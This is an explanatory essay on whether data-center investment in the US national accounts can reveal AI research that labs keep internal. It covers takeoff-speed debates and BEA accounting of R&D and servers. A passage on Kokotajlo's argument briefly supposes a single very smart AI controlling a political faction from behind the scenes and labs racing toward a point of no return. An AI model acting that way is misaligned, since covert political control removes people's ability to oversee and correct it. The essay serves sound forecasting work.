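# Data-center investment as economic evidence of AI research inside companies

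## Hidden AI progress and the parts of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, and its growth is the usual measure of a new technology's effect on an economy. GDP growth is a poor measure for artificial intelligence. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, can use a new model in their own research long before they sell access to it. According to press reports in late 2026, some of them have models far stronger than any the public can buy. Internal AI research, which a company does on and with its own models, brings in no revenue by itself.

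A lab's AI can become much more capable for a time without any unusual change in GDP, because a better model that nobody outside the company uses adds nothing to sales. But the research runs on chips, which need buildings and electricity. Companies spend heavily on all three, and government statisticians count much of that spending as investment, which is one of the parts of GDP. Outsiders may therefore be able to learn something about hidden research from data-center investment (the spending on data-center buildings and on the computers, networking and power equipment in them). How much they can learn depends on some accounting and on an older dispute about whether GDP is worth watching at all.

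### Christiano's output-doubling test

AI risk researchers use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from modest to very great effects on the world, and they have disagreed for years about its speed. Early definitions were based on how long the takeoff lasts. The research group AI Impacts cites those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses economic output instead. It defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

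For the world economy to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Doubling in one year takes 100% growth. Even the "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth in history. The test is whether a period of growth near the first rate comes before a period near the second. Christiano expects it will, because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it would already transform the economy. If he is right, faster GDP growth would give people years of warning before the explosive stage.

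The warning could be short even if AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily and much faster than the rest, yet be too small to matter until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 and, with some ordinary growth in human output, the total slightly more than doubled, so the takeoff counts as slow.

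If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 50 to 200 and the total from 150 to 300. The total grew by only about 70% in the preceding four years, assuming human output grew at 3% a year. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is near a tripling of AI output each year.

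### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that forecasters should not tie their questions to GDP. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and any great acceleration in world output, but different capabilities may be responsible for each, with different delays. To speed up the whole economy, firms must design products, test them, build factories and displace incumbents, and the AI must cost less than the workers it replaces. But controlling a political faction from behind the scenes might take only a single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that both the capabilities and the delays match. Kokotajlo thinks the point of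 no return will probably come first, but he allows that it could come years after growth takes off.

Two of his scenarios bear on research inside companies. In "hoarding tech", the superpowers drift into a sort of cold war and most of the world's best AI research is not for sale, even though the technology could accelerate world growth. In the other, a "sonic boom" in research tools, AI speeds up research, including the research that produces the next AI tools, and the tools improve faster than they spread. By the time one generation of them has pushed world growth past 3% a year, researchers have built a series of better ones, and at least one of these can bring the point of no return very quickly. This can happen without secrecy, because selling and installing a product takes time, and researchers can build its successor meanwhile.

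Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was apparently still on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. This is weak evidence about AI, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it.

In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that he had discussed it with Christiano, who was not convinced. Christiano expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, short enough for firms to deploy a system and speed up the economy before a substantially better one exists. The two mainly disagree about whether people put AI to use about as fast as it improves, and neither had data that could settle the question.

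Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the more extreme position. When he and Christiano discussed *Takeoff speeds* in 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that world GDP would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He also sketched, as one possibility among many, a history that takes place almost entirely inside a lab. The staff use a system on a dozen internal experiments, set its successor to work on its own design, get excited by the result, and give it ten times the GPU time (GPUs are the processors on which most AI runs). The lab has no customers in this scenario, but it still needs a supplier of processors.

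Defenders of the slow-takeoff view can use this point. Revenue is an unreliable measure of AI's importance because it depends on where one firm ends and another begins. A lab that rents chips from a cloud company generates a sale, but a lab that belongs to the chips' owner, as Google DeepMind does, can run the same experiment at a similar cost without generating one. So if large technology companies use most of their AI output internally, cost may be a more reliable measure, especially where many buyers compete for computing power and bid its price up towards what they think it is worth. However, cost measures what companies were prepared to spend on research, which may differ greatly from what the research achieved.

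### How GDP adds up

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US accounts, defines GDP in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as a sum of four kinds of spending: personal consumption, private investment, government consumption and investment, and net exports. Written out:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because consumption, investment and government spending already include purchases of foreign goods. The minus sign does not mean that imports reduce a country's production. If a US company imports a server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change.

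GDP also equals the sum of value added across all industries. Value added is what a business earns from its production minus the cost of its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up. In BEA's example of a kayak maker, these inputs include fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. If a kayak sells for $1,000 and uses up $600 of inputs, the value added is $400. For AI, the important distinction is between intermediate inputs and investment. A data center uses up electricity as it runs, so the electricity is an intermediate input, but its servers count as investment because they last for years.

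In *AI Dark Output*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, uses the term "dark output" for work that AI does but the national accounts fail to register. It contrasts that work with AI's visible costs in data centers, GPUs and electricity. The contrast is sound, but one of the examples is wrong. In it, a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service from an outside provider with $10 of AI used internally, and SemiAnalysis says GDP falls by $9,990. By BEA's definition, GDP need not fall at all. The service was an intermediate input, so if the firm's sales hold up, its value added rises by the $9,990 it saves, which offsets the provider's loss. GDP at current prices would fall if the buyer were a household, because the service would then be final consumption. In the business case, the accounts would show a more profitable firm but not AI's part in the change.

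Nominal GDP is measured in current dollars, and real GDP is adjusted for inflation. According to BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020), any table not labeled "real" is in current dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal GDP grew 5.6% and real GDP grew 3.4%, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Both rates are annualized, so they show the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. BEA divides the quarter's GDP by that of the quarter before, raises the result to the fourth power and subtracts one. Real GDP grew 0.8% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which compounds (before rounding) to the 3.4% in the headlines. Annualizing makes fast-growing categories look even faster. For example, a category that grows at an annualized 37.4% has grown by about 8.3% in the quarter.

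### Invisible in the total, or invisible everywhere

The statement that AI progress does not show in GDP can mean that total growth looks ordinary, or that every component of GDP does. Kokotajlo's scenarios support the claim about total growth but give no reason to believe the claim about components, which is much stronger. The two are easy to confuse. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, another forum post, asks which metrics would have shown that computers were replacing typists, given that GDP did not.

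For AI, investment is an obvious candidate. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported these annualized growth rates from BEA's advance estimate:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Total GDP | 3.4% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% |
| Business investment, excluding housing | 12.7% |
| of which information processing equipment | 37.4% |
| of which software | 9.6% |
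| of which research and development | 7.5% |
| Housing investment | −3.3% |

A reader who saw only the first row would not guess the fourth, partly because a category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 40% adds only 0.8 percentage points to total growth. Imports offset some of that. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, noted that net exports reduced growth in the same quarter because purchases of foreign chips and other AI-related goods surged. Changes in the components can also offset one another. Wiseman attributes the fall in housing investment to high mortgage rates, while Rainey writes that data centers crowded out home building. If Rainey is right, the AI boom raised one part of investment and lowered another, and the total showed only the difference.

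Total growth is also noisy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annualized growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. No one could identify a technology boom from that series alone, but AI does affect it. After more data arrived, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the advance estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, driven by the AI buildout and software. By one widely quoted estimate, technology investment accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. AI is therefore "invisible in total growth" only in the sense that the total alone doesn't identify it as a cause. The spending visible in the components of GDP is mostly the cost of building AI rather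 than the value of what AI produces.

### From research to recorded investment

That cost is useful evidence about internal AI research if four premises hold:

1. Faster internal AI research needs more computing power.
2. More computing power needs new chips, power equipment and buildings.
3. Statisticians record the purchase of these things as investment.
4. Analysts can work out how much of the recorded investment belongs to AI research.

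Which items on the list matter depends on the direction of the inference. Concluding from flat investment that no lab has greatly sped up its research requires assuming that research needs computing, that computing needs new equipment, and that the equipment appears in the accounts. How the spending is divided hardly matters, since there is no surge to attribute. But if investment surges, whether research is surging too depends mostly on how much of the spending is for research, because the same data centers also run models for paying customers, and a boom in sales would produce the same figures.

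Each link could plausibly fail. Researchers may find methods that give the same performance with less computing, or a much better model with the same amount. Yudkowsky compares this to human evolution, in which a fairly small number of genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like animal produced far wider abilities. The analogy shows that large gains need not require proportionally large inputs, though it proves little about AI research.

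A company can also increase its computing for research without buying more equipment, by taking chips away from its customers and giving them to its researchers. Kokotajlo describes an extreme case in which a government partners with a leading technology company, requisitions all the major computing centers in the country, and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The project would use an immense amount of computing power, but investment could stay flat if the centers already existed.

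The national accounts also record investment by where it takes place, so a data center that an American lab builds abroad counts toward the other country's investment. When a lab imports equipment for use at home, the spending shows up in domestic investment but may barely change GDP, because imports are subtracted.

Attribution is the hardest of the four to establish. The 37.4% growth rate in the table covers all information processing equipment, regardless of who bought it or why. That category includes both a bank's new office computers and the servers a lab uses to train its next model.

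## How AI research is recorded in the national accounts

The national accounts count servers and buildings as investment when a company buys or builds them. The research a lab does with them also counts as investment, even if the lab never sells the result. A model that stays inside the company therefore adds to GDP, but the amount depends on what the lab spent rather than on what the model can do.

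BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, divides business investment into structures, equipment and intellectual property products. All three are produced assets that businesses use in production for more than a year. Intellectual property products are software, research and development (R&D), and original works such as films and books. BEA has counted software as investment since 1999 and R&D since 2013.

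Before 2013, BEA treated R&D as an intermediate input, so a secret project would have left GDP unchanged. Suppose a lab pays its researchers $1 million and sells nothing. Under the old rule, their pay raised value added by $1 million, but the lab's profit fell by the same amount. Under the current rule, the research counts as a $1 million asset that the lab has produced, so GDP rises by $1 million.

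### One training project, step by step

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates what it costs to install, run and rent one rack of AI servers, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Training a frontier model takes many racks, but one is enough to show how the accounting works.

When a cloud company buys a server rack for about $3 million, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts the purchase as equipment investment. The building, electrical systems, cooling and other items cost about $1.4 million more per rack. BEA counts most of this as investment in structures, which include equipment that is an integral part of a building. The land under the rack costs another $120,000, which is not investment because land isn't produced. So about $4.4 million of the $4.5 million total is investment, but if the rack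 is imported, BEA subtracts its $3 million when calculating GDP.

The rack then costs about $190,000 a year to run, including $105,000 for electricity. These are intermediate inputs.

The lab in this example owns no computers. It rents the rack for a year and uses it to train a model. Carpinelli and colleagues found list prices of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year in October 2025, and the example uses the lowest. Assume that the lab also pays its researchers $3 million and has no other costs. BEA's method values the research at what it cost, $9.6 million, and counts that sum as investment in intellectual property. In millions of dollars, and assuming that everything comes from within the country, the year's production looks like this:

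| | Output | Bought-in inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company and other suppliers | 0.2 | not counted here | 0.2 |
| Cloud company | 6.6 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Lab | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Total value added | | | 9.6 |

The total value added equals the R&D investment because the research is the only final product. The rent includes the cost of the electricity, and the value of the research includes the rent, so GDP counts both as part of the research.

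Carpinelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion more directly. In a table of examples, they class a model that OpenAI trains on Amazon's cloud as investment in intellectual property, as if the computing itself were a final purchase. The table classifies other uses of the same kind of computing differently. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, a foreign firm's use of a US data center is an export, and the Department of Defense's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending. Computing that a car maker rents to run its production line is an intermediate input, so it is not counted separately in GDP.

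Economists disagree about how much AI computing is an input to other production and how much goes straight to final users. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, write that most AI production counts as an intermediate good and nets out of GDP. Similarly, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the latest international accounting standard, treats cloud computing as mainly an input to other production. Carpinelli and colleagues instead assume that a large share goes to final users, though they know of no data on the split. The dispute matters little for research. BEA also treats the computing a lab uses for R&D as an intermediate input, but it includes the cost in the value of the R&D asset, which counts as investment in GDP.

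The data center's location matters more. If the lab rents the rack in a foreign data center, the $6.6 million is an import of services. US R&D investment is still $9.6 million, but only the researchers' $3 million counts toward US GDP.

### Why the server and the rent both count

GDP measures production, so it counts both the server and the computing that the cloud company rents out. The manufacturer produced the machine, and the cloud company then used it to produce a year of computing. This is not double counting, even though the rent repays the cloud company for the server. Similarly, a taxi counts as investment when the taxi company buys it, and passengers' fares count as consumption afterwards.

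Some overlap remains because GDP is a gross measure and does not deduct for assets that wear out or become obsolete. If the rack and its surroundings last five years, about $0.9 million of each year's rent only offsets their loss in value. GDP included that value when the equipment was new and includes it again in the rent. Statisticians call the loss "consumption of fixed capital", and BEA subtracts it from gross investment to get net investment. The deduction is large for AI servers, which lose value quickly as better chips arrive.

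Adding the $4.4 million of data-center investment to the $9.6 million of R&D investment gives the correct contribution to gross production over the two stages. But the sum overstates the resources the country has devoted to AI research, because part of the R&D investment pays for the data centers.

The rent, $6.6 million a year, also exceeds the whole cost of installing and running the rack. Carpinelli and colleagues use such prices to estimate that an AI data center pays for itself in around one year, with a considerable margin for error. They leave out the cost of the cloud company's software and management, idle time, failed chips and the discounts in long contracts. A frontier lab that rents thousands of racks for years probably pays well below the list price, so $6.6 million per rack is better treated as an upper figure for what its research would add to the accounts.

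### Valuing research that nobody sells

When one company does research for another, the price gives its value. Most AI research has no such price. Guci, Medeiros and van Duym (2025), in *Concepts, Data, and Methods for Preparing Experimental National and State-Level R&D Production*, explain that the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis measures R&D for sale by receipts. It measures "own-account" R&D, which an organization does for its own use, by adding up its costs, which are employees' pay, purchased goods and services, and capital services.

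Capital services are what a company would have to charge itself for using its own equipment. They include depreciation and a return on the money tied up in the equipment. BEA counted only the depreciation until its 2018 revision, which added the return for the years from 2007 onward.

Most of the figures come from National Science Foundation surveys of what businesses and universities spend on R&D. US investment in R&D was $1,003 billion in 2023, of which businesses funded $727 billion. Guci and colleagues put the value added in producing R&D at $702 billion. Most of the $301 billion difference consists of intermediate (bought-in) inputs, so these make up at most about 30% of the value of US R&D as a whole. In the rack example they make up 69%, because the lab rents its most expensive tool.

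Whether BEA classes a lab's work as R&D or as software also matters. BEA counts both as intellectual property and values both at cost, but it estimates that cost differently for each. A company that develops a program to sell copies of it, or to build it into other products, is doing R&D, while one that writes a program for its own use is producing own-account software. A model that only the lab's staff will use could be classed as either.

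BEA estimates investment in own-account software by multiplying the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages and halving the result, because it assumes they spend about half their time on new software. It then adds other costs using typical ratios of purchased inputs to pay. A frontier lab can spend far more on computing per employee than an ordinary software firm, and ratios taken from whole industries would miss much of that spending. The R&D figures instead come from surveys of companies' actual spending, so AI research is more likely to appear at full cost if it counts as R&D.

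The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. According to the handbook, BEA bases its advance estimate of business R&D on "judgmental trends". For later estimates it uses R&D expenses from the financial reports of publicly traded companies and survey data on revenues in service industries. Alphabet and Meta publish such reports, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and a private lab's spending is fully counted only when the annual surveys come in. If BEA still works as the 2019 handbook describes, the R&D figure in an advance estimate is largely a projection, and a surge in research at one or two private labs would not show up in it.

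### Renting compared with owning

A lab whose parent company owns its chips, such as Google DeepMind, pays no rent for them, so BEA has to value the lab's computing from the cost of the equipment. This can make its research look much smaller than identical research at a lab that rents its chips.

Suppose the company in the example owns the rack. Assume, for illustration, that the $4.4 million of equipment and structures lasts five years and should earn a 10% return. Depreciation is then about $0.9 million a year and the return about $0.4 million, so capital services come to $1.3 million. With $0.2 million of running costs and $3 million for researchers, the year's R&D is worth $4.5 million:

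| Cost of the year's research ($ million) | Lab rents | Company owns |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rent | 6.6 | 0 |
| Running costs | included in rent | 0.2 |
| Capital services | included in rent | 1.3 |
| R&D investment | 9.6 | 4.5 |

Both columns have the same researchers, chips and model, but R&D investment, and therefore GDP, is $5.1 million higher when the lab rents. The difference is the rent minus the owner's costs. It would be smaller if the lab had negotiated a discount or if the equipment wore out faster. With a three-year equipment life, the figure for the owned version rises to about $5.1 million.

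Investment in the data center is $4.4 million whether the lab rents or owns it. An analyst comparing a lab that rents with one that owns would therefore learn more from the equipment each uses than from its recorded R&D. Equipment is also more informative about changes over time, because a lab that stops renting and builds its own data center could record less R&D while its research compute grows.

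Under the United Nations draft, a customer that rents a server on a long-term contract for dedicated use is the server's "economic owner" if the customer bears the operating risk. The contract is then a financial lease, which amounts to buying the server on credit. If a lab's contract were treated this way, the server would count as the lab's investment instead of the cloud company's. Total national equipment investment would stay the same, but a breakdown by owner would change, and the lab's R&D would include capital services instead of rent.

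### AI and data in the 2025 standard

BEA's rules mostly follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for measuring an economy. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) adopted a new version in June 2025. The previous version, from 2008, has no separate category for AI.

The updated System of National Accounts treats AI as a kind of software. Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund, *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, lists a recommendation to add an "of which" line for AI under computer software, which countries could use to separate AI from other programs where they find it useful. The line would not separate a frontier lab's unreleased model from a bank's fraud detector, and it would presumably exclude research that a country classes as R&D.

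In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), staff at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), say they do not view AI itself as a type of asset. In their view, pursuing and using AI leads companies to invest in other assets, such as R&D, software and chip-making machinery, and BEA's tables do not show AI separately within any of these. However, they note that the National Science Foundation's surveys have identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019, which gives a direct, though slow, count of reported AI research spending.

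The new standard makes a larger change to the treatment of data. Under the United Nations draft, data is a produced asset if someone has recorded, organized and stored it in digital form and it brings an economic benefit in production. Companies produce most data for themselves, so statisticians value it at cost, like in-house research. The facts that the data describes have no value of their own in the accounts. If a lab collects text from the web, statisticians count the expense of collecting and preparing it, however useful the text turns out to be. If the lab uses data only once, to develop a single model, the draft also allows statisticians to include the cost of that data in the value of the model.

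The United States does not yet count data as a capital asset in its headline figures. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* describes two staff papers on how to do so. One of them, *Toward Economics Statistics On* by José Bayoán Santiago Calderón, finds that the change would have raised average US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. That figure covers all data in the economy, so the part attributable to AI training must be smaller.

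### A private model, a discovery and an expense

When a model is used only by researchers at the lab that built it, GDP includes the cost of training it as R&D investment. The cost of running it is also included, because the computing is an input to the lab's next project, but the value of the model's work is not. If the model uses $1 million of computing in a month to do a job that would have taken $10 million of researchers' time, R&D investment rises by $1 million. If the lab then employs fewer people, recorded research may fall even though the lab is doing as much as before.

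GDP includes more of the benefit of AI when a company sells what it makes with AI. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting software for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, and GDP rises by $100. Any saving from the tool adds to the company's profit. Research for a lab's own use is not sold, so it has no selling price or profit to record. BEA values it at cost, which means any cost saving lowers its recorded value.

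A discovery that doubles a lab's research output without changing its costs is even harder to see in the accounts. A lab that spends $100 million two years in a row has the same R&D investment in current dollars each year, whether it produces one good model or two. Brookings' *Counting AI* criticizes valuation at cost because the accounts understate real output if fine-tuning or a new tool doubles the useful service from a model while recorded cost stays flat.

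Adjusting for inflation under BEA's method does not make one lab's discovery show up in real R&D. BEA calculates real R&D by dividing spending by a price index built from the costs of doing research, such as wages, materials and depreciation. It adjusts the index for productivity, but for two broad groups, the scientific research industry and all other private industries, and one lab's breakthrough is too small a part of either to register. A price index that tracked the quality of AI itself would produce a very different estimate. The discovery can show up in GDP later, when the lab sells a better product or decides that research now pays well enough to buy more chips. In the second case, the investment figures reflect the lab's response to the discovery.

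If a lab books its computing as an ordinary expense, the treatment in the national accounts depends on what "expense" means. In business accounts, companies commonly charge R&D against the year's profit instead of listing it as an asset. This does not distort the national accounts, because BEA takes the R&D expenses that companies report and reclassifies them as investment.

In their own example, Carpinelli and colleagues count purchases of computing for R&D as investment only if the company records them as R&D. If the lab reports its $6.6 million of rent under another heading, such as general cloud costs or the cost of serving customers, the rent becomes an ordinary intermediate input. The cloud company and its suppliers still add $6.6 million of value, but the lab's value added falls by the same amount because it has used up the computing without producing a recorded asset. GDP for the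 year then includes only the $3 million of research pay, assuming the lab reports that correctly. A lab that uses the same chips for research and for customers has to divide the bill between them, so some error of this kind is likely. None of these works estimates how large the error is.

Brookings goes further and argues that firms expense most of their spending on generative AI, so the accounts record it as operating cost. This claim is too strong for frontier labs, because BEA capitalizes reported R&D and estimates in-house software regardless of how firms book them. The claim fits companies that adopt AI better, because they spend money on reorganizing work, retraining staff and building prompt libraries, little of which counts as R&D or software.

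Even when a lab's server rent is recorded under the wrong heading, the cloud company's purchase of the server still counts as equipment investment. This makes equipment investment the more dependable record of research compute. However, Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may misclassify some GPU servers as intermediate inputs, which would make measured data-center investment too low as well.

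## How much is being invested in US data centers

The national accounts have no line for AI or for data centers as a whole. BEA records the building under structures, the servers under computers and the network switches under communications equipment, so anyone who wants a total has to piece it together. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), suggests using three sources together: large technology companies' capital expenditure, the Census Bureau's data on data-center construction, and BEA's data on investment in computers.

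### Company capital expenditure

Most news reports measure this investment by capital expenditure (capex), which companies report every quarter as purchases of property and equipment. According to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft spent $370 billion in 2025 and planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. Worldwide capex by US technology companies is now close to $1 trillion a year.

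A trillion dollars of hyperscaler capex equals about 3% of US GDP, but part of it pays for data centers in other countries. The research group Epoch AI uses 70% as the approximate share spent in the United States, which would be about $700 billion.

Not all of that is for data centers, either. Amazon is consistently the largest spender, and Soto and colleagues point out that much of its capex pays for warehouses and delivery. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on its books. Their share of its new spending could be higher, because the books include warehouses from earlier years. Capex also includes land, which the national accounts do not count as investment.

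Leasing, by contrast, makes hyperscalers' capex understate data-center investment, because it leaves out the construction costs of the developers they lease from. As leasing becomes more common, adding up the spending of a few famous companies will miss more of the total. The government figures avoid this problem because they include US data centers no matter who owns them.

### Data-center construction

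The Census Bureau publishes a monthly figure for private data-center construction, which it counts as a type of office construction. In October 2026 the figure reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, 93.9% more than a year earlier (Peck 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). The annual rate for ordinary offices was $45.9 billion. Data centers now make up more than two-thirds of private office construction, up from 11% before the pandemic.

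Of the three sources, only this one covers data centers alone, but it leaves out most of their cost. In the rack example, the server cost about twice as much as the building and everything else around it. In another Federal Reserve study, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimate a similar split nationwide from 2024 data, with structures accounting for 30% of data-center investment and high-tech equipment for 70%.

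The timing also differs, because Census counts construction month by month as the work is done but counts equipment when a company buys it. Builders have to finish much of a data center before anyone can fill it with servers, so Soto and colleagues treat construction as an early sign of demand for computing.

The monthly figures can change a lot after publication. In early 2026 Apricitas reported construction at a record annual rate of about $42 billion. Peck's growth figure implies that the annual rate was already about $54 billion in October 2025, so Census has evidently revised the earlier months upward.

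### Investment in computers

BEA's category "computers and peripheral equipment" covers servers, the most expensive part of a data center. Businesses invested $149 billion in this category in 2023, $179 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, they invested at an annual rate of $406 billion.

The category also covers the laptops and printers that any business buys, but it leaves out some data-center equipment. Most network switches, for example, are counted as communications equipment, along with mobile phones and broadcasting gear. Brandsaas and colleagues add that the series excludes equipment a company assembles for itself from purchased parts, so a hyperscaler that builds its own servers may invest more than the figures show.

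BEA relies mainly on import data to estimate recent investment in computers. *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, Inside the Suits' check of a claim by the US Treasury secretary, quotes BEA as saying that its third-quarter estimate for equipment was "based primarily on data for imports". Using import data makes the quarterly figures more timely, but customs records do not show who will use the equipment.

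By the same article's calculations, annualized spending on information processing equipment, the wider category that includes computers, rose by $214 billion between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which was 72% of the increase in all equipment investment. BEA has since revised the third quarter, and AI-related capital spending went up again, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

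Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. Computers have usually become cheaper for a given performance, so real investment in them grew faster than spending. Epoch AI still described the data that way in June 2026. But prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annualized 13.1% in the third quarter (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Inside the Suits puts real growth in computer spending at 38% a year over the first three quarters of 2026, while BEA's current-dollar series grew at an annualized 56% over the first two quarters.

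### The above-trend method

Analysts separate AI servers from office computers by estimating how much businesses would have spent on computers without the AI boom. They extend the pre-boom spending trend to the present and attribute any spending above it to AI.

Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* applies the method to computers' share of GDP and excludes anything built abroad, even by US companies. The trend runs from 2015 to 2022. In the first quarter of 2026, the calculation goes roughly as follows, taking GDP as $32 trillion a year:

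1. Computers made up about 0.55% of GDP in 2015 and 0.62% in 2022. A straight line through the annual shares reaches about 0.66% by early 2026, which is $210 billion a year.
2. Actual investment in computers was $384 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. The excess over the trend is about $170 billion, or 0.54% of GDP.
3. Data-center construction was running at roughly $60 billion a year, judging by the later Census figures. That adds 0.2%.
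4. Networking equipment adds at least $25 billion, or just under 0.1%.

For the last step, Epoch AI makes its own estimate, because BEA's figures for communications equipment include too much other equipment. Arista has 19% of the world market for Ethernet switches in data centers. Dividing its sales in that market by 0.19 gives a world total of about $36 billion a year in late 2025, and 70% of that is $25 billion. Epoch AI then adds an estimate for InfiniBand, a different type of network that Nvidia sells.

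The four steps give a total of a little over 0.8% of GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a much higher figure, 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The difference is probably that the 1.4% includes all investment in computers, not only the excess above trend. Counting all $384 billion of computers brings the total to nearly 1.5%. The starting figure of 0.7% also supports this explanation, because above-trend spending should have been close to zero before the boom, while computers alone were already 0.6% of GDP. So 1.4% is probably the share of all computing infrastructure, of which AI accounts for perhaps 0.8 percentage points.

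There is good evidence that most of the excess is for AI. Epoch AI finds that the growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely follows both US net imports of GPUs and Nvidia's sales to US customers. But the trend is only an estimate of what businesses would have bought without AI. If they bought more laptops than usual, the method would count the extra laptops as AI investment. If they postponed buying laptops, perhaps to save money for AI, some of the spending on AI servers would only bring the total back up to the trend, and the method would miss it.

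### A check against building projects

Brandsaas and colleagues tested a version of the above-trend method against records of individual data centers. They also fit the trend from 2015 to 2022, but to dollars instead of shares of GDP. They add construction but not separate networking equipment. They also leave out software, because recent changes in software spending reflect much besides data centers.

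The project records come from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building plans. They list the planned cost of each data center, which usually seems to include the equipment, and show when a project starts, finishes or is abandoned. Developers abandoned a third of about 1,700 past projects. The rest took an average of 11 months to get from plan to construction. Building time depends on size, and a $1 billion project typically takes about 19 months.

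The researchers used these averages to simulate how the projects known in September 2025 would turn into spending. In each of 1,000 runs, they assumed that a different random selection of projects was abandoned and spread the cost of the others evenly over construction. The simulated spending was close to the above-trend estimate in the period the official data also covered.

The agreement between the two estimates is useful support, because the project costs don't depend on an assumption about how many laptops businesses buy. But the estimates are not fully independent. Census draws its own sample of construction projects from Dodge, so the two will partly agree about buildings regardless. Their agreement about equipment, which is the larger part of the total, is more informative.

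On average, the simulations forecast that data-center investment would rise from about $60 billion a year in late 2024 to $180 billion in late 2025 and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. The same above-trend formula, applied to the data now available, gives about $200 billion for late 2025. For the second quarter of 2026 it gives roughly $290 billion, about $220 billion of it for computers and the rest for construction. That is well below the average forecast but within the range of $240 billion to $450 billion that covered 90% of the simulations. The shortfall may have arisen because developers started late or dropped more projects than usual, or because BEA missed some of the equipment, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

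A few huge projects, such as Stargate, account for much of the forecast's range. National investment is visibly lower in simulations where developers abandon them, so the forecast depends partly on decisions by a handful of companies.

### How much the baseline matters

Brandsaas and colleagues report that the trend is similar if it ends in 2021 or 2023 instead of 2022. This still holds with newer data. For the second quarter of 2026, estimates of ordinary computer spending using the three end dates range from about $175 billion to $185 billion a year, a small difference compared with actual spending of $406 billion.

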